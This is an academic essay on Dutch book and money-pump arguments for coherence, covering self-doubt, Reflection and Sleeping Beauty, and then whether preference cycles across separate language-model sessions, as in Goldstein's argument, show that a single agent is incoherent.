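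Charlotte's credence that London is a capital city is exactly 0.75, but she has a credence of only 0.8 that this is her credence. The bookmaker offers her £0.80 now in exchange for £1 if her credence about London is 0.75. She thinks this is fair and accepts. Her credence is 0.75, so she pays £1 and loses £0.20 overall. The bookmaker could tell from the spreadsheet that she would accept the bet and lose it.

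Mahtani thinks that Charlotte may still be coherent. People can be coherent without being certain of their blood group or whether they are in love, and the same seems true of their own credences. If Charlotte's loss showed that she was incoherent, every coherent agent would have to be introspective, meaning certain of its own credences.

The equal-information condition would clear Charlotte, since the bookmaker knows her credence and she does not, but it would also clear people who do seem incoherent. Alan has a credence of 0.6 that all whales are mammals and 0.5 that not all of them are. Like the person whose credences about rain added up to 1.01, he would buy a bet on each claim and be certain to lose, in his case £0.10. If Alan is as unsure of his credences as Charlotte is of hers, the bookmaker again knows more than the agent does. If that were enough to disqualify the Dutch book, Alan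 could escape criticism just because he was unsure of his own credences.

### Bets that lose whatever the words mean

Mahtani uses an idea from logic to distinguish Alan from Charlotte. A set of sentences is logically inconsistent if they cannot all be true, whatever their non-logical words mean. "All pencils are fish" is false, but it would be true if "pencils" meant cats and "fish" meant mammals. However, "all pencils are fish" and "there is a pencil that is not a fish" cannot both be true, whatever "pencil" and "fish" mean.

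The test for credences works the same way. The bookmaker may now know facts about the world, but not what the subject-specific words on the spreadsheet mean. An agent is incoherent only if she would accept a set of bets that loses money under every interpretation of those words. Alan's bets lose £0.10 whether "whales" means whales or bicycles, because exactly one of his two claims is true either way.

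Charlotte's bet does not lose under every interpretation of its words. If "credence" meant half of a person's actual credence, the sentence "Charlotte's credence is 0.75" would be true only if her actual credence were 1.5. Nobody's credence can be that high, so the sentence would be false and she would keep the £0.80. Her loss therefore depends on what the word "credence" means, so she passes the test.

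We can apply this test to preferences. If Ines pays to swap the beach for the city, the city for the mountains and the mountains for the beach, she ends up with the option she started with, whatever places the three words name. So she fails the test. Pierre passes, because his ticket trades return him to his original trip only if "Londres" and "London" name the same city.

The result of the test doesn't depend on how hard a conflict is to find, so Nora could spend her life looking for the problem and still fail. Her bet on a peaceful seating loses however we interpret the guests' names and the word "feud", because no arrangement at three tables separates all the pairs on her list.

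Pust argues in *Dutch Books and Logical Form* that Mahtani's account fails to support some very plausible coherence requirements and does not undermine the argument against agents like Charlotte. An account based on logical form might be too lenient. Someone with a credence of 0.6 that Sam is a bachelor and 0.5 that Sam is unmarried seems incoherent, because all bachelors are unmarried. A bookmaker could profit by selling her a bet on the first claim and buying one from her on the second. But if "unmarried" meant "tall" and Sam were a short bachelor, she would make money on these bets, so they do not reveal incoherence by Mahtani's standard.

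The test can also be too strict. "There are at least two things" contains only logical words, so changing the meanings of other words does not affect it. A bookmaker who knows that it is true can profit from anyone who doubts it, although that person seems deluded rather than incoherent. Mahtani acknowledges this problem and considers restoring a limit on what the bookmaker knows about the world.

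Mahtani's later paper, *Dutch book and accuracy theorems* (2020), is more pessimistic. It argues that we can interpret the mathematical results behind these arguments in several ways, that each attempt to base a requirement on them faces problems, and that they cannot justify any principle of rationality.

### Delia's distrust of her later self

An agent can also be exploited over time because she expects her own judgment to get worse. Delia has read that kebabs are healthy, and her credence that they are is 0.7. She has a credence of 0.2 that she will get drunk and, by 10 pm, have a credence of 0.9 that kebabs are healthy. She does not regard this change as evidence about kebabs, so her credence that they are healthy, conditional on the change happening, is still 0.7.

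The bookmaker offers Delia two bets at the start of the evening. The first costs £0.04 and pays £0.20 if her credence that kebabs are healthy is 0.9 at 10 pm. The second takes effect only if her credence is 0.9 at that time, in which case she receives £0.70 and must pay £1 if kebabs are healthy. The bookmaker waits until 10 pm and offers a third bet only if her credence has risen to 0.9. This bet costs £0.90 and pays £1 if kebabs are healthy. Delia thinks each bet is fair when he offers it.

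| | Credence rises to 0.9, kebabs healthy | Credence rises to 0.9, kebabs unhealthy | Credence does not rise to 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First bet | +£0.16 | +£0.16 | −£0.04 |
| Second bet | −£0.30 | +£0.70 | £0 |
| Third bet | +£0.10 | −£0.90 | no bet |
| Total | −£0.04 | −£0.04 | −£0.04 |

Briggs (2009) gives the general formula in *Distorted Reflection*. The difference between the two sides of the bets is d(r − n), where d is the agent's credence that she will later have credence r in some claim, and n is her present credence in the claim on the supposition that she will. Here it is 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.04. If r were smaller than n, the bookmaker would take the other side of each bet.

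Delia violates a principle called Reflection, which Bas van Fraassen defended with a Dutch book of this kind. It requires your current credence in a claim, conditional on your later credence in it being r, to be r. This is good advice if you expect to learn something, but not if you expect to be drunk. In Christensen's example, a drug makes people 99 per cent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Knowing that you are about to take it gives you no reason to be more confident beforehand that you can fly.

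Delia passes Mahtani's test because the bookmaker can offer the third bet even when the second doesn't take effect. The bookmaker decides whether to offer the third bet by looking at the spreadsheet, but the second takes effect only if the sentence "Delia's credence at 10 pm is 0.9" is true. Suppose her credence rises to 0.9, but we interpret "credence" so that the sentence is false and "kebabs are healthy" so that it is true. The second bet then never takes effect, and Delia loses £0.04 on the first and makes £0.10 on the third, for a net gain of £0.06.

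Fred, a science student, has a credence of 0.2 that an experiment will give a certain result. His credence in his hypothesis, given that result, is 0.7. But if he saw the result, his excitement would raise his credence to 0.9. This violates conditionalization, the standard rule for learning from evidence, which would have him move to 0.7. A bookmaker can use the same three bets on Fred as on Delia, with the experiment's result in place of the rise in her credence, and Fred also loses £0.04. No interpretation helps Fred, because the second and third bets both depend on the same result. For this argument to work, the bookmaker must know before the experiment how Fred would react. Mahtani leaves open whether a fair test allows this knowledge.

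### Incoherence and self-doubt

Briggs also wants to count Fred as incoherent without counting Delia as incoherent, but tries to do so by changing the world rather than the meanings of words. Someone who believes both a claim and its negation is incoherent, because there is no possible world where both beliefs are true. Someone who believes that she has two such beliefs is self-doubting. She must be wrong about something, since either she has the contradictory beliefs or she is mistaken about having them. But her belief about herself could be true, so holding it need not be incoherent.

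Under Briggs's suppositional test, the bets an agent actually accepts reveal incoherence only if they would lose money at every possible world, including worlds where her credences were different and she would have turned them down. Alan's bets lose at all of these worlds. Charlotte's bet would win £0.80 at a world where her credence about London was 0.6, so it reveals no incoherence.

Suppose Delia stays sober and her credence at 10 pm is still 0.7, so she has made only the first two bets. In a world where her credence rises to 0.9 and kebabs are unhealthy, those two bets would make her £0.86. The loss in the table was certain only because the bookmaker was ready to add a third bet if her credence rose. Briggs concludes that Delia is self-doubting, and that there is nothing wrong with this if she has grounds to doubt herself.

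Some philosophers go further and reject every Dutch book argument that spreads bets over time, because a bookmaker can also profit from two people who merely disagree, as Christensen pointed out. Briggs replies that reasoning and planning require a person's earlier and later credences to fit together better than two strangers' credences do.

Briggs's test has trouble with agents who know themselves well. It covers only worlds where the agent's evidence is true, because otherwise Fred would pass it too. In an earlier paper, *Diachronic Dutch Books*, Mahtani points out that an agent's own credence can be part of her evidence. Suppose you are eating spaghetti and suspect that by next year you will have forgotten it. Your credence next year that you ate spaghetti tonight would be only 0.1, because you eat it about one night in ten. You violate Reflection, but you pass the test and count as merely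 self-doubting. Now suppose that next year someone will offer you a bet on tonight's dinner, and you will learn your credence from your own answer. Your credence is then part of your evidence, so the test covers only worlds where you have that credence, and the bets lose at all of them. You would fail the test only because you had come to know yourself better, which would be an odd reason to call you incoherent.

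Briggs accepted this result in correspondence with Mahtani, on the grounds that a coherent agent must be certain that she will respond correctly to her evidence, not just do so by luck. Mahtani thinks this standard is too high. A spectator at a chess match hears from an expert that one player can force checkmate in two moves. She works through the moves quickly and correctly identifies the player, but she is not certain that she is right. It seems wrong to call her incoherent for lacking that certainty.

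### What the agent could have worked out

The tests so far vary either the wording or the facts about the world. In *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, Zollman and Dorst (2024) instead examine what makes a contest between an agent and a bookmaker fair, and they change the usual condition in three ways.

The bookmaker and the agent should have the same evidence, but they need not have the same knowledge. Suppose an agent is looking at a coin that has landed heads but still has a credence of 0.5 in heads. A bookmaker who looks at the coin knows more than she does. But she already has the evidence and has failed to use it, so it would be strange to forbid him to look.

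The bookmaker and the agent should also have the same cognitive limits. If we don't want to criticise an agent for failing to solve an NP-complete problem, the bookmaker must not be able to solve one either. This rules out the bookmaker who used a proof about the seating plan to exploit Nora.

Finally, the agent must be able to know from her own perspective that the bets will lose her money. If a surgeon secretly changes the agent's credences overnight, a bookmaker might profit from the change, but she could not have foreseen it, so Zollman and Dorst do not count this as a sure loss.

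These changes help with Alan if he can work out what his credences are, since he could then have foreseen the loss. To see whether agents can always do this, Zollman and Dorst compare two agents who know today that someone will toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, each agent will learn this and become certain of it. If it lands tails, each will learn nothing and her credence in heads will stay at 0.5. Each agent's expected future credence in heads is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, but her credence today is 0.5, so she violates Reflection.

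An agent could work out tomorrow that the coin landed tails if she knew both that heads would have made her certain of heads and that she is unsure. Each of the two agents lacks one of these pieces of knowledge. The first, whom Zollman and Dorst call unstable, knows tomorrow that she is unsure, but she has lost her earlier conviction that heads would make her certain. She now takes seriously the possibility that the coin landed heads without her learning it. The second, who is non-introspective, still knows that heads would make her certain, but she does not know that she is unsure. After tails, she has a credence of 0.5 that the coin landed heads and that she is certain it did.

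### Three ways to arrange the bets

In the first arrangement, the agent posts a price equal to her credence for each bet, and the bookmaker may buy or sell at that price. Today he pays her $0.50 for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin lands heads. If she posts $1 for the same ticket tomorrow, he does nothing. The coin has landed heads, so she pays out $1 and loses $0.50 overall. If she posts $0.50, he sells her two tickets on heads for $1 in total. The coin has landed tails, so her tickets are worthless and she again loses $0.50 overall.

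This works on both agents. The bookmaker learns how the coin landed from the agent's own price, without looking at the coin. But the non-introspective agent could make the same inference. She could notice that she is about to post $0.50, infer that she is unsure, and conclude that the coin landed tails. She would then change her price to $0 before he could profit. The unstable agent already knows that she is unsure, so she learns nothing new from noticing her price.

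In the second arrangement, the bookmaker names the price and the agent accepts any bet that seems fair to her. Today he buys ten tickets on heads from her for $5. Tomorrow he offers to sell one back for $0.99. If she accepts, she is certain of heads, and she owes him $9 on the nine tickets he keeps. She has received $5 and paid $9.99, so she loses $4.99. If she refuses, the coin must have landed tails. He then sells her twenty tickets for $10, which seems fair to her at a credence of 0.5, and she loses $5 in total. The non-introspective agent can again protect herself by noticing that she refused the $0.99 ticket and concluding, as the bookmaker did, that the coin landed tails.

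In the third arrangement, the bookmaker has to decide today which bets he will offer on both days. He may no longer react to what the agent does. He can still exploit the unstable agent with these two bets, where the amounts are her gains and losses in dollars:

| | Heads, and she is certain of it | Heads, but she is unsure | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today's bet | −1 | −100 | +2 |
| Tomorrow's bet | 0 | +7 | −3 |
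| Total | −1 | −93 | −1 |

Today she is certain the middle case will not happen, so she expects the first bet to gain her 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.50. If she is unsure tomorrow, she thinks the middle case and tails are equally likely, so she expects the second bet to gain her 0.5 × 7 − 0.5 × 3 = $2. If she is instead certain of heads, the second bet costs her nothing. She accepts both and loses at least $1 in every case.

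No set of fixed bets can exploit the non-introspective agent. Her credences tomorrow will be either the same as today's or certain of the truth, so she never does worse by letting her later self decide. Suppose someone will offer her a ticket on heads tomorrow for $0.90. If the coin lands heads, she will buy it and gain $0.10, and if it lands tails, she will turn it down. She could satisfy Reflection by ignoring the evidence she gets when the coin lands heads, so that her credence stays at 0.5 either way, but then she would miss the gain. Zollman and Dorst think it is not obvious that being incoherent would be worse for her than ignoring evidence. But they think she should satisfy Reflection if she can do so by learning from her own behaviour.

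| Arrangement | Unstable agent | Non-introspective agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She posts prices | Loses | Loses unless she learns from her price |
| He offers bets and reacts to her answers | Loses | Loses unless she learns from her answers |
| He fixes all the bets in advance | Loses | Cannot be exploited |

### Why reliable action matters

The non-introspective agent can learn from her behaviour only because she knows that she acts on her credences. If she always pays up to her credence for a bet and never more, she can find out any credence by seeing what she would pay. Zollman and Dorst compare this to carrying a perfectly reliable brain scanner. Anyone who has one can learn her own credences as soon as she acts, and so stop violating Reflection.

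It is less clear whether we may criticise her before she has seen what she would pay. If seeing this is like using a brain scanner, she lacks information. If it is more like drawing an obvious conclusion from what she already believes, her failure to do it looks more like a failure of reasoning. The same question arises for preferences. Someone who does not know whether she prefers the beach or the mountains can imagine a travel agent offering her both, and we may disagree about whether she is experimenting on herself or just thinking about the question.

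People's behaviour is not perfectly reliable, though. On one model from cognitive science, the mind imagines a number of cases and counts how often the claim is true, rather than reading off a credence directly. Suppose someone's credence in a claim is 0.6 and she imagines ten cases. About one time in six, the claim will be true in four or fewer of them, and she will act as though it were more likely false than true. She could learn something about her credence from turning down a bet, but not its exact value. If she could not remember or combine enough of her choices, she could remain ignorant of that value however often she acted.

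Allowing for noisy behaviour makes introspective failure more realistic, but it also causes trouble for Dutch books. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in heads and 0.75 in tails will lose money on average, but noise may lead her to refuse one of the bets and avoid a loss. No set of bets is certain to exploit her, although her credences are incoherent. Zollman and Dorst suggest judging her underlying credences as if the noise were absent. They leave open how much the bookmaker and the agent may then learn from her actions. An evaluator who uses trades to look for preference cycles has the reverse problem, because someone with a consistent ranking could make a few careless choices and end up paying to get back what she had.

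### A bookmaker with Sleeping Beauty's memory

Some agents know exactly what they believe but cannot keep track of what they have done. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and put her back to sleep. They wake her again on Tuesday only if the coin landed tails, after a drug has erased her memory of Monday. When she wakes, she cannot tell what day it is. Philosophers disagree about whether her credence in heads should then be 1/2, because she has learned nothing about the coin, or 1/3, because tails leads to twice as many awakenings.

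Christopher Hitchcock uses a Dutch book to argue for 1/3. *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, by Bradley and Leitgeb, sets it out as follows. Suppose Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 throughout. On Sunday, a bookmaker offers her a £15 bet on tails at even odds. Each time she wakes up, he offers her a £10 bet on heads at even odds.

| | Sunday's bet | Monday's bet | Tuesday's bet | Total |
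| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads | −£15 | +£10 | asleep | −£5 |
| Tails | +£15 | −£10 | −£10 | −£5 |

Hitchcock makes the bookmaker go through the same awakenings and take the same drug as Beauty, so that he never knows more than she does. The bookmaker can still carry out his betting plan, because he only has to offer the same bet whenever he wakes up.

A bookmaker who has not taken the drug could also exploit Beauty if her credence in heads on waking is 1/3. On Sunday, he offers her a £15 bet on heads at even odds. On Monday only, he offers her a bet that wins £10 if the coin landed tails and loses £20 if it landed heads. She thinks this second bet is fair if she does not know that he offers it only on Mondays. If the coin landed heads, she wins £15 and loses £20. If it landed tails, she loses £15 and wins £10, so she loses £5 overall either way. A bookmaker who had taken the drug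 could not tell the days apart and would have to offer the second bet at every awakening. Beauty would then win it twice if the coin landed tails and make £5 overall.

So the bookmaker needs no extra information to exploit a Beauty who bets at even odds every time she wakes up. Bradley and Leitgeb accept this but deny that her credence of 1/2 is at fault, because they think someone with that credence should refuse the bets on waking. They ask you to imagine betting on a coin that has already landed, where a trickster has swapped all the money for undetectable forgeries if and only if it landed heads. Your credence in heads should be 1/2, but you should not bet on heads at even odds, since you would either win worthless paper or lose real money. Beauty's bets on heads are similar because she makes one bet if she is going to win and two if she is going to lose.

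Her average result supports this diagnosis. If she accepted every bet except Sunday's, she would win £10 on heads and lose £20 on tails, for an average loss of £5. Sunday's bet only makes the loss certain.

Other philosophers disagree about what the bets show. Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, find Bradley and Leitgeb's criticism unconvincing, but have other worries about Hitchcock's argument and construct a new Dutch book in favour of 1/3. According to *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, Joseph Halpern has shown that a Beauty with a credence of 1/3 can be exploited too. *The Sleeping Beauty Problem* (2025) points out that all such arguments must assume something about how Beauty's bets depend on her credences. So to show that someone's attitudes conflict, we need to know both that the bookmaker is fair and that those attitudes make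 it reasonable to accept the bets.

### Money pumps with a fair trader

Gustafsson's coffee drinker meets all of these conditions. The trader has no advantage over her, because she knows her three preferences and the whole sequence of offers, and she can easily work out that she will pay for a cup she could have kept for free.

An agent who is unsure of her preferences can lose money even if they do not form a cycle. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee but is only 80 per cent sure that she does. A trader who knows this could pay her £0.80 for a promise to pay him £1 if she prefers tea, and she would lose £0.20, just as Charlotte did. So an evaluator who wants to expose a cycle should let the agent trade the options themselves, not bets about how she ranks them.

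Pierre's trader fails the condition because he knows that Londres is London. If the trader had only Pierre's evidence, he could still sell Pierre the two tickets by chance, but neither of them could know that Pierre would end up with the trip he started with. The salesperson who exploited the forgetful car buyer also fails the condition, having seen all the scores and chosen which ones to reveal.

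The conditions are harder to apply to Ines. Suppose the trader has the same memory loss, keeps no notes, and can think about only one pair of holidays at a time. Each time they meet, they both realise that she would prefer another holiday to the one on her ticket, and he charges her 1 to swap. After three swaps she has paid 3 and has her original ticket back, though the trader never knew more than she did.

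The trades therefore satisfy the equal-information condition as philosophers usually state it. But neither Ines nor the trader could have known beforehand that she would lose money, because they would have had to think about all three preferences together. Beauty, by contrast, can write down the whole plan on Sunday, before she loses any memories, and work out that accepting every bet will cost her £5. Zollman and Dorst's requirement that the loss be knowable from the agent's perspective would therefore allow the Dutch book against Beauty but not the money pump against Ines.

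Ines's preferences may still be incoherent. The equal-information condition specifies when a loss is good evidence of incoherence, but an agent may be incoherent even if nobody can exploit her fairly. Even so, the evaluator cannot use Ines's losses to show that she overlooked something she could have found.

If Ines had a diary that recorded her choices, she and the trader could both read it and work out that the trades lead back to the beach. The loss would be knowable even if she never opened the diary, as long as its contents count as evidence she already has. Whether they count is less clear than it is for the coin in front of the agent's eyes, because she would have to get the diary first. A trader who makes each offer to a language model in a separate session has a much greater advantage, since he can keep every answer while the model sees none of its other answers. It is also unclear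 whether he is trading with a single agent.

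## Whether answers given in separate sessions belong to one agent

A husband and wife share a bank account. His credence that it will rain tomorrow is 0.5 and hers is 0.8. A bookmaker buys a bet from him for £50 that pays £100 if it rains, and sells her an identical bet for £80. If it rains, he pays £100 and she collects £100. If it stays dry, neither bet pays anything. The account loses £30 either way, although each of them has coherent credences and accepted a bet that seemed fair.

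In 1991 the philosopher David Christensen used Dutch books against two people to show that a sure loss need not reveal any irrationality. If a husband and wife disagree about the weather, a bookie can offer each of them bets that together guarantee the couple a loss. Neither spouse need be irrational, because coherence requirements apply to the attitudes of one agent. So an evaluator who finds a conflict between answers that a language model gave in separate sessions has to explain why the sessions are more like one person than like this couple.

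Christensen criticized the Dutch book that spreads its bets over time, since replacing the later self with a second person turns it into a two-person book. Miller (2022), in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, accepts the comparison but draws the opposite conclusion. Computer scientists call a fault Byzantine if a component can report arbitrary values and the system cannot detect this from the inside. Miller finds the same problem when two friends add up a restaurant bill and get different totals. At least one of them has made a mistake, but they cannot tell which from the totals alone. Miller argues that ordinary Dutch books, Dutch books over time and disagreements between peers all depend on uncorrected faults of this kind, so there is no principled reason to count only ordinary Dutch books against an ideally rational agent.

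A disagreement between a husband and wife is a better sign of malfunction when it concerns a restaurant bill than when it concerns the weather. The bill has one correct total, but they may have read different forecasts and each responded reasonably to what they read. Differing preferences are an even weaker sign. If one prefers tea and the other prefers coffee, a trader could make money by swapping the contents of their kitchen cupboard back and forth, even though neither of them had malfunctioned.

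### One person at different times

Fickle Frank, a physicist, changes his mind about quantum mechanics several times a day without getting any new evidence. At a conference in Frankfurt, a dozen physicists defend a dozen different interpretations. Frank seems irrational in a way that the other physicists do not. Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), explains this difference by their evidence rather than by the fact that Frank's opinions all belong to one person. The physicists at the conference may disagree because they have different evidence. If they all had the same evidence, as Frank does from one hour to the next, they would have to agree too.

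A time-slice is a person as they are at one moment. Hedden holds that the attitudes a time-slice ought to have do not depend directly on the attitudes the person has at other times, and that your beliefs about your own past and future attitudes matter in the same way as your beliefs about other people's. Sarah Moss has defended a closely related view. Hedden supports his view with a case in which a machine scans a woman in New York, destroys her body, and creates exact copies in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the original, but we can work out what the Los Angeles copy should believe from its evidence without settling that question.

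On this view, a Dutch book over time is like a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Fred, the science student, lost £0.04 because seeing a result would raise his credence too far. Suppose the bookmaker adds a penny to each bet to make it better than fair. The earlier Fred then expects to gain by accepting his bets whatever the later Fred does, and the later Fred expects to gain by accepting his. Yet both would have preferred that neither had accepted. Hedden thinks this result no more shows that Fred is irrational than it would show that two prisoners are.

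Under this theory, a traveller whose tastes really change every morning is not irrational for having different preferences on different days. Ines makes each trade on a different day, but her preferences do not change. She is disposed today to make all three choices, so if such dispositions count as preferences, a single time-slice of her has the whole cycle.

The theory gives different results for beliefs and preferences when we apply it to language models. Hedden thinks that a body of evidence supports exactly one state of belief. If two sessions have the same evidence and give different probabilities for rain, at least one of them falls short of ideal rationality, whether or not they belong to one agent. But Hedden's paper covers only belief. Two people who read the same brochures may reasonably prefer different holidays, so when two sessions express different preferences, we still have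 to decide whether those preferences belong to one agent.

Podgorski (2016) objects that processes such as reasoning take time and are subject to their own requirements. In *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, Hedden replies that reasoning may be subject to requirements, as long as they derive from more basic requirements on a person's attitudes at one time. Either way, a single session looks more like one process than a set of sessions does. When a model works through a proof in one session, every later step depends on the text of the earlier steps, whereas an answer in one session is not a step towards an answer in another.

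### Minds in separate parts

David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. The three beliefs are inconsistent, although any two of them are consistent. Lewis explained in 1982 that his beliefs had been divided into fragments, which guided him in different situations and never all at once. Robert Stalnaker developed a similar view, in which each part of a divided mind is coherent and each action can be rational given the part that guides it.

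*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021) gives a theory of choice for agents who can use a piece of information for some purposes but not others. Suppose two people are trying to find an English word that ends in "MT". Both know the word "dreamt" and can spell it, but only one of them thinks of it. To predict what each will write, we need to know what information they have and which of it they can use for this task. Elga and Rayo represent a mind by a table that pairs each type of situation with a coherent set of credences. In each situation, the agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility according to the credences listed for it.

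They mention that rows could also contain different values. We can use this to describe Ines, with a higher number for a holiday she likes better:

| Choice on offer | Beach | Mountains | City |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beach or mountains | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Mountains or city | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| City or beach | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Each row is a transitive ranking, and Ines always picks whichever of the two holidays ranks higher in the row she is using. Her choices form a cycle only when those made using different rows are combined.

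But if an evaluator may add a row whenever two choices conflict, everyone's choices will be rational, just as Herb's were when he could count the same shares as two options. Elga and Rayo say that the rows should be fine enough to capture an agent's dispositions but coarse enough to describe them systematically. They also think that rationality often requires people to bring the parts of their minds together by thinking. Someone who is offered a bet on a complicated sentence can accept it, refuse it, or stop to think, and thinking may be the best of the three. Ines cannot join her rows together however long she thinks. A language model that has to reply at once with a single letter also has little opportunity to do so, even within a session. (The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who thinks theories of this type are promising, still calls them a crude simplification.)

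These theories start with one agent and divide it up, but they do not specify where the agent ends. A two-row table could also describe the husband and wife. One difference is that Lewis could notice his mistake just by thinking about the street and the railway together, whereas the wife has to ask her husband what he believes and decide how far to trust him. Separate sessions resemble the couple in this respect, because the model receives an answer copied from another session as text that it may accept, question or ignore.

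### Goldstein's argument

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Simon Goldstein argues that the way language models produce text makes them exploitable. (He is not the Goldstein who thought Pierre should have been more circumspect.) Given some text, a model assigns a probability to each word or part of a word that could come next. The system then outputs the most likely one or draws one at random according to those probabilities.

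Goldstein asks us to imagine a model that has to choose between two of three actions, A, B and C. Its probabilities for the answers behave as though it were uncertain which of four orderings was right:

| Ordering, best first | Probability | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 0.4 | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | 0.2 | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | 0.2 | A | C | C |
| C, B, A | 0.2 | B | C | C |
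| Most likely answer | | A, by 0.6 to 0.4 | B, by 0.6 to 0.4 | C, by 0.6 to 0.4 |

Each ordering is transitive, but the most likely answers form a cycle. This is the same as Condorcet's paradox in voting theory. If five voters had these orderings, two with the first and one with each of the others, majorities would prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Goldstein finds a similar problem with probabilities. Suppose A and B cannot both be true, and the model is uncertain which of three coherent views about them is right. The model is prompted for the dollar price at which it would be willing either to buy or to sell a bet that pays $100.

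| View | Probability | Price for A | Price for B | Price for "A or B" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.4 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Most likely answer | | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Average | | 21 | 25 | 46 |

The model's most likely answers are 30 for A, 40 for B and 30 for "A or B". A bookmaker sells it bets on A and on B for $70 in total and buys a bet on "A or B" from it for $30. The payouts cancel out whatever happens, so the model loses $40. A person who was uncertain among the three views would use the averages, which are coherent because 21 and 25 add up to 46. According to Goldstein, the problem arises because choosing the most likely answer is a different task from working out what something is worth.

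### How often the cycle would arise

The argument assumes that a rational model's word probabilities are consistent with what the words mean. For example, the probability of "yes" to "is A true?" should equal the probability of "no" to "is A not true?". Real models have broken this rule. Some learned that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space but could not say who the first woman in space was, though larger models made this mistake less often. Goldstein accepts that a model could avoid cycles by breaking the rule in a particular way, but expects this to make it worse at predicting text.

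The argument also requires the probability to be spread over several orderings. Goldstein thinks that training encourages this, partly because human writing is varied and partly because training penalises extreme predictions. But an uncertain model can still avoid the cycle. If one ordering has a probability above 0.5, the most likely answer to every question follows that ordering. A model can also be consistent when no ordering is that probable. Suppose the probabilities are 0.4 for A > B > C, 0.3 for B > A > C and 0.3 for B > C > A. The most likely answers are B over A by 0.6 to 0.4, A over C by 0.7 to 0.3, and B over C with certainty, so the model ranks the options B > A > C.

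Goldstein's claim that the design of these models guarantees cycles is therefore too strong. If we picked probabilities for the six possible orderings of three options at random, with every combination of probabilities equally likely, a result from voting theory implies that only one in 16 combinations would give a cycle. But 500 outcomes contain over 20 million groups of three, so a model could still have many cycles unless the orderings it is uncertain about largely agree. Goldstein recognises that the amount of incoherence depends on how much they agree.

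Goldstein thinks a model that draws its answers at random is worse off, because it can be exploited if it gives any probability to two different orderings. Such a model can contradict itself by choosing B over C in one session and C over B in the next. But a model divided between the orderings A, B, C and A, C, B would never produce a cycle of three, because it would always rank A first.

Random answers also make cycles harder to interpret. In Goldstein's example, the chance that three independent answers form a cycle is 0.6³ + 0.4³, or 28 per cent. Someone who tossed a coin for each answer would produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time, so an experimenter would learn almost nothing from seeing one cycle. Asking each question in hundreds of sessions and taking the most common answers would reproduce the cycle in the table. But then we have to ask whether those majorities are anyone's preferences,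 as we might ask about the five voters.

### The agent of the model and the agent of the session

Goldstein's results concern independent queries. Within a session, Goldstein sees no barrier in principle to coherence. After calling A 30 per cent likely and B, which excludes A, 40 per cent likely, a very capable model could give "A or B" the required 70 per cent. Goldstein therefore distinguishes the agent of the model, which would have to hold the attitudes behind the model's answers in every session, from the agent of the context, which lasts only one session.

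A session could become coherent if each answer rules out the orderings that conflict with it. Suppose the first question is about A and B, and the model chooses A. This leaves the ordering A, B, C with a probability of 0.4 and C, A, B with 0.2, so the model then chooses B over C and A over C. But if the first question is about C and A, the model chooses C and has to keep C above A for the rest of the session. Two sessions can therefore end up with opposite preferences between A and C just because the questions came in a different order, even though neither session contains a cycle. Experiments are needed to determine how consistent real models become when they can see their earlier answers.

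Goldstein compares this to resolute choice, in which people stick to their earlier decisions. Someone with a preference cycle who has already chosen A over B and B over C could refuse to swap A for C, even though they prefer C. They might have acquired a coherent ranking, or they might still have the cycle and be acting against one of their preferences. Goldstein leaves open which description fits a session.

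If each session is a separate agent, we might dismiss the cycle as a disagreement between agents, like the one between the husband and wife. This is less convincing if the model always gives the most likely answer, because then every session starts with the same three dispositions, just as Ines wakes up with the same three preferences every day. The session that chose A over B would have chosen C over A if that had been its first question, so the sessions do not disagree. The husband and wife do, and each has coherent credences. One could reply that the dispositions concern only the first answer, and that a session loses at least one of them as it goes along. But it had all three at the start, even if nobody asked about them.

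A model that draws its answers at random is more like a group of people than a single person, because one session can choose A over B while another, given the same prompt, chooses B over A. But people usually disagree because their experiences or characters differ, while these sessions differ only in the outcome of a random draw.

Goldstein also mentions Murray Shanahan and colleagues, who describe a language model as a device that plays different characters in different contexts. If the agent is a character, the evaluator should compare only answers that the model gives in the same role, because a conflict between answers given in different roles would not show that either character is inconsistent.

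### What the bookmaker remembers

Goldstein remarks that the bookmaker in the Dutch book against the model needs no more information than the model has, which would meet the equal-information condition. But the bookmaker makes his three bets in three sessions and remembers the earlier ones, while the model has no memory of them.

In Goldstein's favour, the bookmaker needs to know only the model's prices, not any facts about A or B, and those prices never change if the model always gives the most likely answer. He could write each bet on a card and have three strangers place one bet each, knowing only what was on their own card, and the model would still lose $40. Bookmakers in these arguments are normally allowed to know the agent's attitudes, and all of the model's dispositions are present in the same network throughout.

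One objection is that whoever wrote the cards needed all three prices to know that the three bets guaranteed a profit, and no session includes more than one price. If the strangers had chosen their bets by chance, neither they nor the model could have known that the model would lose, as with Ines and her equally forgetful trader. The model could work out the loss only if someone asked it all three questions in one session.

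The bookmaker's memory matters more if the model draws its prices at random. If he decides in advance to sell it the bets on A and B and buy the bet on "A or B", he breaks even in the long run, because the average prices are coherent. But if he can collect all three prices from separate sessions before deciding which bets to buy and which to sell, he can make a sure profit whenever the prices don't add up correctly, which is about 83 per cent of the time. His average gain over all cases is about $20.

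| How the model sets its prices | Bookmaker chooses sides in advance | Bookmaker sees all three prices first |
| --- | --- | --- |
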